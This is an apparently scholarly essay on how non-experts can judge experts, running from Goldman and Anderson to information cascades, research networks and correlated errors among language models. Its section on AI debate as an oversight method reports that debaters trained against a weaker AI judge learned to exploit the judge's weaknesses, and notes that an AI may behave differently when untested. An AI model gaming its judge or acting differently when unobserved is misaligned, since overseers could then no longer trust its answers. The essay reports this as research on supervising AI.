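Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric for people who can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric for a novice. She also can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion, so the argument itself gives her little reason to accept it.

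But a novice can watch how the debate goes. Suppose Ann answers every objection that Bob raises, while Bob leaves Ann's objections unanswered. The novice can't tell whether Ann's answers are correct, but the best explanation may be that Ann knows more. Goldman also mentions quick and smooth replies as a sign of expertise, though he trusts these much less because a well-coached witness can produce them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

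In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) proposes a narrower test, which is whether someone responds to an objection at all. In her example, a man who rejects evolution claims that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Someone who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the objection. However, Anderson accepts that he would have passed the test if he had falsely said that two of the fossils were reptiles, so the test doesn't catch people who invent answers.

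### Agreement, credentials and interests

A layperson can find out what other experts think by looking for surveys of specialists, reviews of published research and statements by scientific academies. Anderson tried this for climate change, assuming only a high-school education and the first few results of a web search. She used Wikipedia to find a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

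It also led her to the Oregon Petition, whose organisers claimed that 31,072 people had signed against the consensus. A report that came with the petition imitated an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, down to a fake volume number. Only 3,697 signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. When *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher. So campaigners can inflate the numbers by counting people who don't know the subject. Even experts add little evidence if they only copy one another.

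Credentials are easier to look up. Anderson ranks speakers on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to leaders of the relevant field, and she thinks speakers' word should count for much more once they publish research in that field. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have learned the methods and facts the examiners accept. A whole profession can therefore certify its members in a skill it doesn't have. Goldman thinks the psychologist Robyn Dawes raised serious doubts of this kind about mental health professionals.

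Campaigners can also recruit people whose credentials are real. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, once president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of those casting doubt on climate science. Campaigners also set up their own institutions and prizes. Credentials don't help much when well-qualified people from different fields disagree. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, gives the example of whether children should attend primary school in person during a pandemic.

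A layperson can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a study which found that research on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when non-profits sponsored it, but 5% of the time when pharmaceutical companies did. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But a reader who knows nothing about cancer can reasonably give a favourable result less weight when a pharmaceutical company sponsored the study.

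Conflicts of interest are harder to use as a guide when both sides have them. Climate sceptics who take money from industry reply that climate scientists depend on grants, and Levy thinks a novice will struggle to tell which kind of money distorts research more. Funders can also hide their influence by paying for good research. According to Levy, the tobacco industry funded work on real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, which won it friends among scientists and drew attention away from cigarettes. Anderson thinks laypeople should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as quotations taken out of context, and for researchers who refuse to share their data or who go to the press before making their case to other experts.

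### How an expert's claim becomes checkable

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Worsnip worries that only someone who already knows the answers can check a record. Goldman replies that a statement can be esoteric at one time, meaning that novices can't check it, and exoteric at another, when they can. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up.

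If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, the novice can conclude that the astronomer has some special way of finding out, even without knowing what it is. The same goes for repairs, since someone who can't diagnose a broken air conditioner can still notice that it works again after the engineer's visit.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct forecast when there are many possible answers. A person who guesses the day of the year on which something will happen has one chance in 365 of being right, and about one in 49 million of being right three times running. Luck is a more plausible explanation when the questions are yes-or-no. A guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of getting ten in a row right, but if 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets them all right. A firm can therefore fake a track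 record by issuing many forecasts and advertising only the ones that succeeded. To rule this out, a novice needs the full list of forecasts, fixed before anyone knew the outcomes.

Goldman then extends the method to experts whose records nobody has checked. If a few experts have proved themselves, the people they train plausibly have similar knowledge, and the proven experts can also vouch for others. Cardiff Council needs this kind of extension because its councillors are unlikely to see the extreme flood for which the engineer says the spillway is too small. At most, they can check whether engineers correctly predict how high a lake will rise in an ordinary storm, and then trust that the methods still work for a much larger one.

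### Whether using the cues takes expertise

Levy accepts that Goldman and Anderson picked the right cues, but argues that using them well takes expertise that novices lack. To judge whether scientists agree for good reasons, for example, a novice must know how much they ought to rely on each other's work, and this differs even between branches of one discipline. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge questions outside their own field, as when someone who studies the evolution of viruses decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its harms. We have reason to doubt such judgements, and Levy argues that we have at least as much reason to doubt a layperson who judges between experts, because she has no expertise at all.

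Levy doesn't deny that people use these cues. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, find close parallels between Goldman's list and the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people assess what others tell them. People already pay attention to a speaker's past performance and incentives, and to what the majority thinks. Levy argues that they use the cues to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a rival institution will trust the people it honours.

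Anderson describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues that fits this well. They showed people photographs of supposed authors on climate science, along with their impressive academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors, with the same credentials, called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed.

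Anderson is more hopeful. She thinks people are able to judge experts, but that partisan media, like-minded neighbours and their own values discourage them from doing it properly. The experiment can't settle this, because it shows only what people do when nobody asks them to be careful. Anderson and Levy's disagreement is about what would happen if a climate sceptic worked through the criteria. Anderson expects the sceptic would find the consensus and have good reason to accept it, while Levy expects the sceptic would dismiss it as groupthink.

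Levy thinks his objection applies to track records too. If new brake pads work well, we know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Sometimes even experts disagree about what happened. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer in richer countries, while others have found that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Dishonest parties can also dispute the record, as climate sceptics do with past temperatures. Levy says that if a track record were clear enough to settle a dispute, we would usually have settled it already.

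Track records can be useful even if that last argument is right. Hardly anyone argues about who can predict eclipses, partly because astronomers have such a good record. The disputes that remain are mostly ones that track records could not settle, so they are a poor sample for judging how useful track records are. A group that wants to delegate is often not facing a famous controversy, and it can sometimes create the record it needs. For example, a city choosing a laboratory to test its drinking water can add known amounts of lead to some samples and see which laboratories find it, even if its officials don't understand how the laboratories work.

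Track records therefore avoid the objection only in part. To rely on one, outsiders must be able to see the outcomes soon enough for them to matter. The earlier questions must also resemble the new one, and in the brake pad example they don't. Finally, the trusted party must behave the same way when nobody is testing it, which a group can't assume about an AI system.

Levy wants to improve the conditions in which novices trust, rather than teach them to choose better. He compares their problem to one that arose in trade when towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers. Governments passed laws on the quality of goods, and merchants formed trade associations and stock exchanges, so that buyers could rely on strangers. Levy wants similar arrangements for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He admits that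 this could give governments or companies too much power.

Levy's proposal also brings back the original problem, since whoever decides which news sources are reliable has to know how to tell. But an institution, unlike a single layperson, can register forecasts in advance, publish all of them and pay someone to check the results. The proposal is therefore most promising for questions on which track records are possible, where it would make those records, Goldman's best evidence, much easier to use.

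### Farmers and activists without credentials

Credentials can also mislead people into ignoring a group that knows something important. *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, describes such a case among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. In June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there, saying this would last about three weeks. Its scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, as clay soils do. But the hill soil was acid and peaty, so the caesium kept passing into the grass and then into the sheep. The government soon extended the restrictions indefinitely, and lifted the last of them in Cumbria only in 2012.

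The farmers knew how hill sheep behave and how a hill farm runs over the year, though they had no special knowledge of caesium. When officials suggested keeping the sheep on cleaner grass in the valleys, farmers knew there was too little of it and that they would need it later. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral that binds caesium on fenced plots and tested the sheep that grazed there. Farmers warned that the fencing would spoil the results, because sheep used to roaming the open hills would not thrive in small enclosures. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reasons without acknowledging the farmers' criticism.

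The farmers judged the scientists roughly as Goldman recommends. Only experts could make the three-week forecast in June, but any farmer could check it in July. Farmers also remembered the 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site and the official secrecy about it, which gave them reason to suspect the authorities of protecting the nuclear industry. The scientists, however, had no good way to recognise what the farmers knew, and the farmers were in no position to make them listen.

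Anderson's ranking would not have helped, because it puts laypeople at the bottom. She says that laypeople often have practical knowledge that bears on scientific questions, but her ranking doesn't count it. Bennett considers the objection that farmers, factory workers and activists can be experts without academic credentials, and replies that Anderson may legitimately limit herself to academic expertise. That is fair for academic questions, such as how caesium moves through peat, but the government also needed to know how sheep would behave on a fenced plot, which is not an academic question.

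AIDS activists in the United States had more success, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s many researchers wanted to test drugs on patients who took no other medicines, and to give some of them a placebo. The activists, many of whom had the disease or had friends with it, knew how people who expected to die would behave in such a trial. Some patients had chemists analyse their pills to find out whether they were getting the drug. Others shared pills or hid the other medicines they were taking. This could make the results of a seemingly rigorous trial unreliable. The activists argued for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other drugs, which would also resemble ordinary treatment more closely.

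The AIDS activists won a hearing partly by becoming experts. They read the journals, went to the conferences and learned to talk about virology and statistics in terms researchers respected. Some statisticians already thought the trials were too restrictive and took the activists' side. The activists also had leverage, because researchers could not run trials unless patients enrolled and followed the rules. By the early 1990s they had seats on committees of the government's network for AIDS trials. The Cumbrian farmers had no comparable leverage, because the government could restrict their sales without their cooperation.

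Being listened to did not make the activists right about everything. Some who had fought for faster access to new drugs later worried that regulators were approving drugs on too little evidence. As the leading activists came to sound more like scientists, other patients began to doubt that these activists still represented them.

The activists' dispute with researchers also illustrates Bennett's distinction between believing an expert and following her advice. He imagines a woman with breast cancer who believes everything her doctor says about the available treatments. She may still have good reason to reject the doctor's recommendation if the doctor doesn't understand what matters most to her. Similarly, an AIDS patient could accept that a placebo trial would give a clearer answer and still refuse to join it. Evidence that an expert is competent and honest is enough for believing her, but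 following her advice also requires evidence that she shares or understands the aims of the person she is advising.

### Debates between AI systems

Computer scientists have turned Goldman's evidence from debate into a method for supervising AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. If so, people could get correct answers from systems whose work they can't check.

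In early experiments, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could verify. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate, and AI judges rose from 48% to 76%. The judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, so part of each argument was exoteric, meaning that they could check it themselves. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no hidden text, debate gave AI judges no consistent advantage over answering directly.

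In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them assess claims that researchers had checked against the scientific literature. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for and against a claim, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

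In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Some judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements.

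| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy in both experiments and a single adviser did not, but judges still got a large share of the questions wrong after a debate. In the newer experiment, their accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The result looks firmer when Carro and colleagues add the judges who read a debate before discussing it in a group, which brings accuracy after the debate to 61.3%. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

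Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much harm a lone adviser can do. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% ended with it. Judges who heard one adviser also became badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying they were 50% sure every time. After a debate the score was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

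The evidence on AI judges is mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Unlike the human judges, most of the stronger AI judges could already answer most of the questions without debate, so debate could help them less. These results are therefore weak evidence of how AI judges would perform on questions they could not answer alone.

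Debate also depends on the debaters' own beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect its title describes, which helps the judge when the models believe the truth. But if two copies of one model share a mistake, the copy assigned to argue for the truth will probably be less persuasive. Training may create another problem. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

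Novices have even more reason to be wary when a person debates an AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, persuasion tournament winners and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

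The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and message length. Goldman already doubted that quick and fluent answers were good evidence of expertise, and in a written exchange with a machine they are almost no evidence at all. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, not whether people ended up with true beliefs, so their results don't contradict the debate experiments. When two copies of the same model argue, both are equally fast and fluent, so being right may give one side the advantage. If Cardiff's councillors watched their engineer argue online with an AI system about the spillway, the system would probably persuade more of them, but they could not infer from this that it was right. They could make the contest fairer by limiting the length and speed of both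 sides' answers, or by having a second copy of the system argue for the engineer.

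## When agreement within a group counts as evidence

Anderson's layperson found that 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed about the cause of global warming. Such agreement is evidence because so many specialists are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance. But they could have made it for a shared reason, such as a faulty instrument or a teacher they all trusted, so the strength of the evidence depends on how they came to agree.

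### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the most favourable case in 1785. In his jury theorem, the members of a group vote on a yes-or-no question. Each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. A correct majority needs at least six correct judges. There are 462 ways to pick which six are right, each with a probability of 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁵, so the chance that exactly six are right is 13.2%. The same calculation gives 22.0% for seven, 25.7% for eight, 20.0% for nine, 9.3% for ten and 2.0% for all eleven, and the total is about 92%. With three such judges, the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with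 101 it would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each of the eleven judges were right only 30% of the time, the majority would be right only 8% of the time.

The size of the majority also matters. If yes and no are equally likely before the vote, each vote multiplies the odds by 7 to 3 in favour of the answer it supports, and opposing votes cancel out. A six-to-five vote therefore provides only as much evidence as one judge's vote, while an eight-to-three vote makes the majority's answer 98.6% likely. If all eleven agree, the odds in favour of their answer are more than 11,000 to 1.

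All these figures assume that the members' errors are independent. Statisticians measure departures from independence by the correlation between errors, written ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the members always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for how much the share of correct votes varies when errors are correlated. This implies that n votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.2, eleven judges are worth about 3.7 independent judges, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above five.

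A group can therefore keep making mistakes however many members it adds. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu calculate the error rate that remains when a common factor influences every voter. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the common factor gives their underlying judgements a correlation of 0.2, their formula implies that the majority will be wrong 12% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters.

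### How a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

Errors also become correlated when people watch what others do. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can produce an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them.

Suppose people choose, one after another, between A and B. A is the right answer, but nobody knows this, and both seem equally likely at the start. Each person has a private signal, such as the result of a test, which is right two times in three. Each person also sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

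Ada goes first and follows her signal. If Ben's signal matches her choice, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so he tosses a coin.

| Ada's signal | Ben's signal | Chance | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4/9 | Both choose A |
| A | B | 2/9 | Half the time both choose A, otherwise they differ |
| B | A | 2/9 | Half the time both choose B, otherwise they differ |
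| B | B | 1/9 | Both choose B |

Ada and Ben therefore both choose A with probability 5/9, both choose B with probability 2/9, and differ with probability 2/9.

Cara comes next. If Ada and Ben both chose A, the odds are 5 to 2 that A is right. A signal for B would halve those odds to 5 to 4, which still favours A, so Cara chooses A whatever her signal. Dan can work this out, so he learns nothing from Cara's choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he chooses A too, as does everyone after him. If Ada and Ben had both chosen B, everyone after them would have chosen the wrong answer too.

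If Ada and Ben differ, their signals cancel out and Cara starts over, as Ada did. This continues until a pair agrees. A pair is 5/2 times as likely to agree on A as on B, so the crowd settles on the right answer with probability 5/7, or about 71%, compared with 67% for one person acting alone. A thousand people who have watched one another choose are therefore barely more reliable than one, although a majority vote on the private signals of 101 people would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The 71% figure assumes that people toss a coin when their evidence is balanced. If they followed their own signals instead, the crowd would be right 80% of the time, whatever its size.

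A cascade can also end suddenly, because so little evidence supports it. If a thousand people have chosen A and someone then publishes a new test result, of the usual reliability, that favours B, the odds on A fall to 5 to 4. The next person whose own signal favours B will choose B. A group whose long-standing trust in a source collapses over one bad result may not be overreacting, because it may never have had much reason for that trust.

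Real people usually see more than what others chose. They can ask for reasons, and some have much better evidence than others. But the model still explains why an outsider should ask how many people in a unanimous group examined the question before hearing what the rest thought.

### Goldman and Coady on counting followers

Goldman drew a similar lesson for his novice. If most experts side with Ann against Bob, their number alone does not show that Ann is more likely to be right. Suppose Ann is a guru whose followers believe whatever she believes. Goldman compares how likely their agreement is if her view is true with how likely it is if her view is false. They would agree with her in both cases, so even a hundred followers give the novice no more evidence than Ann's opinion alone. The same applies to a rumour that the novice hears from ten people who all got it from one source.

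Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle does not always hold. He claims that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

When followers depend only partly on a leader, their agreement can add a lot of evidence. Suppose the leader is right 70% of the time, and a follower accepts all of her correct views but notices one in five of her mistakes. If he agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises from 70% to 74%. If ten such followers agree with her, and each would have noticed a random fifth of her mistakes, independently of the others, the chance rises to 96%. But if they would all have noticed the same fifth, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same book, it stays at 74%.

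Goldman could accept all of this, because he asks only that a follower be more likely to accept a view when it is true than when it is false. Complete copying is the harder case, but even there his calculation takes the leader's reliability as given, and a novice often doesn't know it. Someone who now repeats everything Ann says may have chosen her after carefully comparing her with her rivals. His choice is then evidence that Ann is reliable, although his agreement with her on any particular question adds nothing. But if he chose Ann because she was already popular, as Cara did when she followed Ada and Ben, his choice is not evidence of her reliability.

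Copying does more harm when it looks like independent judgement, which makes the councillors in Cardiff an easier case. Everyone knows that they are relying on one engineer, so if they vote unanimously for work on the spillway, nobody will mistake their votes for dozens of opinions about flood hydrology.

### Miller's conditions for a consensus

Outsiders can rarely measure the correlation between experts' errors. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), suggests what they can look for instead. He thinks we may infer that experts know something from the fact that they agree if knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. Other explanations are that they agree because it suits their interests, that they hit on the truth by luck, or that something has misled them all. Miller proposes three conditions that help rule these out:

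- Social calibration: the experts use their terms in the same sense and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: the consensus seems to rest on several kinds of evidence, obtained by different methods.
- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, outlook and interests.

Suppose hydrologists agree that the spillway at Roath Park Lake could not cope with an extreme flood. If some of them mean a flood expected once in 1,000 years and others mean one expected once in 10,000, they lack a shared standard (calibration) and may not actually agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if rainfall records, traces of ancient floods and computer models all lead to the same estimate, because one mistake is unlikely to affect all three. It is also stronger evidence if some of the hydrologists work for reservoir owners, who have to pay for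 bigger spillways and would welcome a smaller estimate.

Miller's conditions are in tension. The shared assumptions and standards that calibrate experts make their agreement meaningful, but experts who share them will also share any mistakes in them. Diversity helps only when the differences between people would expose the mistake in question. A group of men and women from several countries and political parties may be unlikely to share a political bias, but they could all have used the same faulty rainfall table. Apparent consilience therefore seems the most valuable of the three conditions, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to check, since she has to know whether two methods are separate.

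### When researchers share all their results

People in a cascade go wrong because they hide their evidence, but Zollman (2007) shows in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a group that shares everything can also go wrong. He imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one that everybody understands. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the two more optimistic researchers test the new one.

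The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When the four share these results, their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so nobody tests it again, and work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would still have thought the new treatment about 56% likely to be better, and would have tested it again.

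Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed. In some groups the researchers formed a ring, so that each saw only two neighbours' results. In others, everyone saw everyone's results. He ran each arrangement 10,000 times. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but the fully connected groups were faster when they did reach it. A wheel, which is a ring with one member connected to everybody, fell in between on both measures.

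Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six researchers. Four of the five most accurate six-person networks had so few connections that removing any one connection would have split the group in two. In sparse networks, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few researchers, and others keep testing the new treatment long enough to correct the error. Disappointing results led about four times as many people to change treatments in fully connected six-person groups as in sparse ones.

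This finding became influential, but it depends heavily on the numbers used in the model. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated them with success rates for the new treatment of up to 70%, groups of up to 100 researchers and up to 6,000 trials per researcher in each round. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data per round, and the treatments were almost equally good. In easier cases, it only slowed the researchers down. In their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

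Their criticism is convincing about what a group should do. A group whose studies are too small can run larger ones, which addresses the cause of the problem without losing the benefits of sharing results. But Zollman's explanation still holds for some hard questions. When the evidence is weak and only the optimists are collecting it, a group can abandon a good idea too early, so it may be worth paying a few people to keep testing ideas everyone else has abandoned.

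Pressure to conform creates a different problem. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds a desire to act like one's neighbours to models of this kind. This desire generally makes a community less likely to act successfully, and it can stop accurate beliefs from spreading. A large part of the community may even believe the truth but act against it, in which case outsiders who judge the group by its members' actions will misread their beliefs. However, conformity can improve people's choices in models where they do not gather or share evidence over time.

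### Deference among people working on AI risk

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on reducing the risk that AI will destroy humanity, argues that deference led his own community astray. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about this risk, strongly influenced those who joined him in working on it. Benson-Tilsen thinks that, partly as a result, they put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", his term for convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. He calls this a correlated failure that nobody in particular caused.

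He includes himself. When people asked him in about 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he argued at length that it would help make AI safe. He now wishes he had said that his main reasons were that Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. He suspects that the community's consensus that AGI will arrive within ten years is also weaker than it appears, because many people believe it on the word of a few others.

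Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay *Dangers of deference* explains how this goes wrong. When people pass on an opinion without saying where they got it, their listeners count the same evidence several times. Choosing whom to trust by seeing whom others trust makes the problem worse. A group that thinks alike also leaves many worthwhile options unexplored.

Like Hardwig, he thinks people have to defer on most questions. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* he suggests that they do so openly, by naming their sources, separating what they have seen for themselves from what they have heard, and referring critics to the person they rely on. If they change their estimate after hearing other people's, they should report the original as well. People in charge can help by saying whether they want others to believe in a plan or only to carry it out.

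These remedies fit the cascade model well. If Cara says she is choosing A because Ada and Ben did, but that her own test favours B, Dan has her evidence as well as her choice. If everyone did this, the group would be as reliable as its pooled signals allow. In practice, though, admitting to deference can be embarrassing. Benson-Tilsen wants people to treat "I am deferring to Carol about this" as a respectable answer, though less respectable than original work.

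In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that openness would have been enough. He thought some of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes were obvious at the time, and that people planning to spend their careers on the subject could have formed their own views. Benson-Tilsen answered that he has often urged newcomers to defer less, but that some deference is unavoidable. He still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the topic, so he thinks the case shows how harmful deference can be even when people choose the right person. Wei Dai seems right about this example, because although a newcomer can reasonably rely on others for a year or two, some people in the field need to work through its main strategic choices themselves.

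Benson-Tilsen's account is one participant's reading, and he presents it tentatively. He has not counted how many people chose technical work because Yudkowsky had. Some people may have chosen it for similar reasons without deferring to anyone, because they were good at mathematics and enjoyed it. It is also hard to know whether an earlier campaign to persuade the public would have worked.

### Asking several language models

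Someone who doubts one AI system's answer may ask several others and accept the majority answer. If the systems answer separately, they can't copy one another, so no cascade can begin. But developers train language models on much of the same text, using similar methods, so the models may make the same mistakes even when they answer separately.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used published results from two leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs of models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more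 accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

Random picking is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even students who have never met tend to choose the same wrong answers. The figures therefore show that models' mistakes are far from random, but not that models are more alike than people are.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compares AI models with people. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Across three sets of questions, he estimated that ten people's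 votes would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and to only 2.0 on a different test where the models chose the better of two replies. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation slightly. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, so a user can't get independent opinions simply by choosing different brands.

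Newer and better models can be even more alike in the mistakes they still make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, they would be right in more than 99% of the cases where they agreed. With a correlation of 0.56, they would be right in about 95% of those cases, so a user who is 92% sure after asking one model should be only slightly more confident after a second one agrees.

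Disagreements between such models also reveal a smaller share of their mistakes. When the doctor and the diagnostic program erred independently, their disagreements included seven in ten of the program's mistakes. With the numbers above, the two models would disagree on about 6.5% of questions, and those would include only about four in ten of each model's mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a larger vote by putting 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

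| | Models | Average model | Majority | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, better reply | 3 | 92% | 93.3% | about 93% |

Their conclusion is too strong. The majority did better than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average one by almost ten percentage points. Taking the vote would have been a good choice for a user who didn't know which model was best, though one who did should have used that model alone, since the weaker ones could only outvote it. But a user needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

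Correlations also vary a great deal with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from other research and because all forecasters err in the same direction when an event surprises everyone. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while several other models had correlations of about 0.90 with one another. But in Kohli's experiment, versions of Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, at 0.60. A user therefore can't rely on a correlation measured on one kind of question for another kind.

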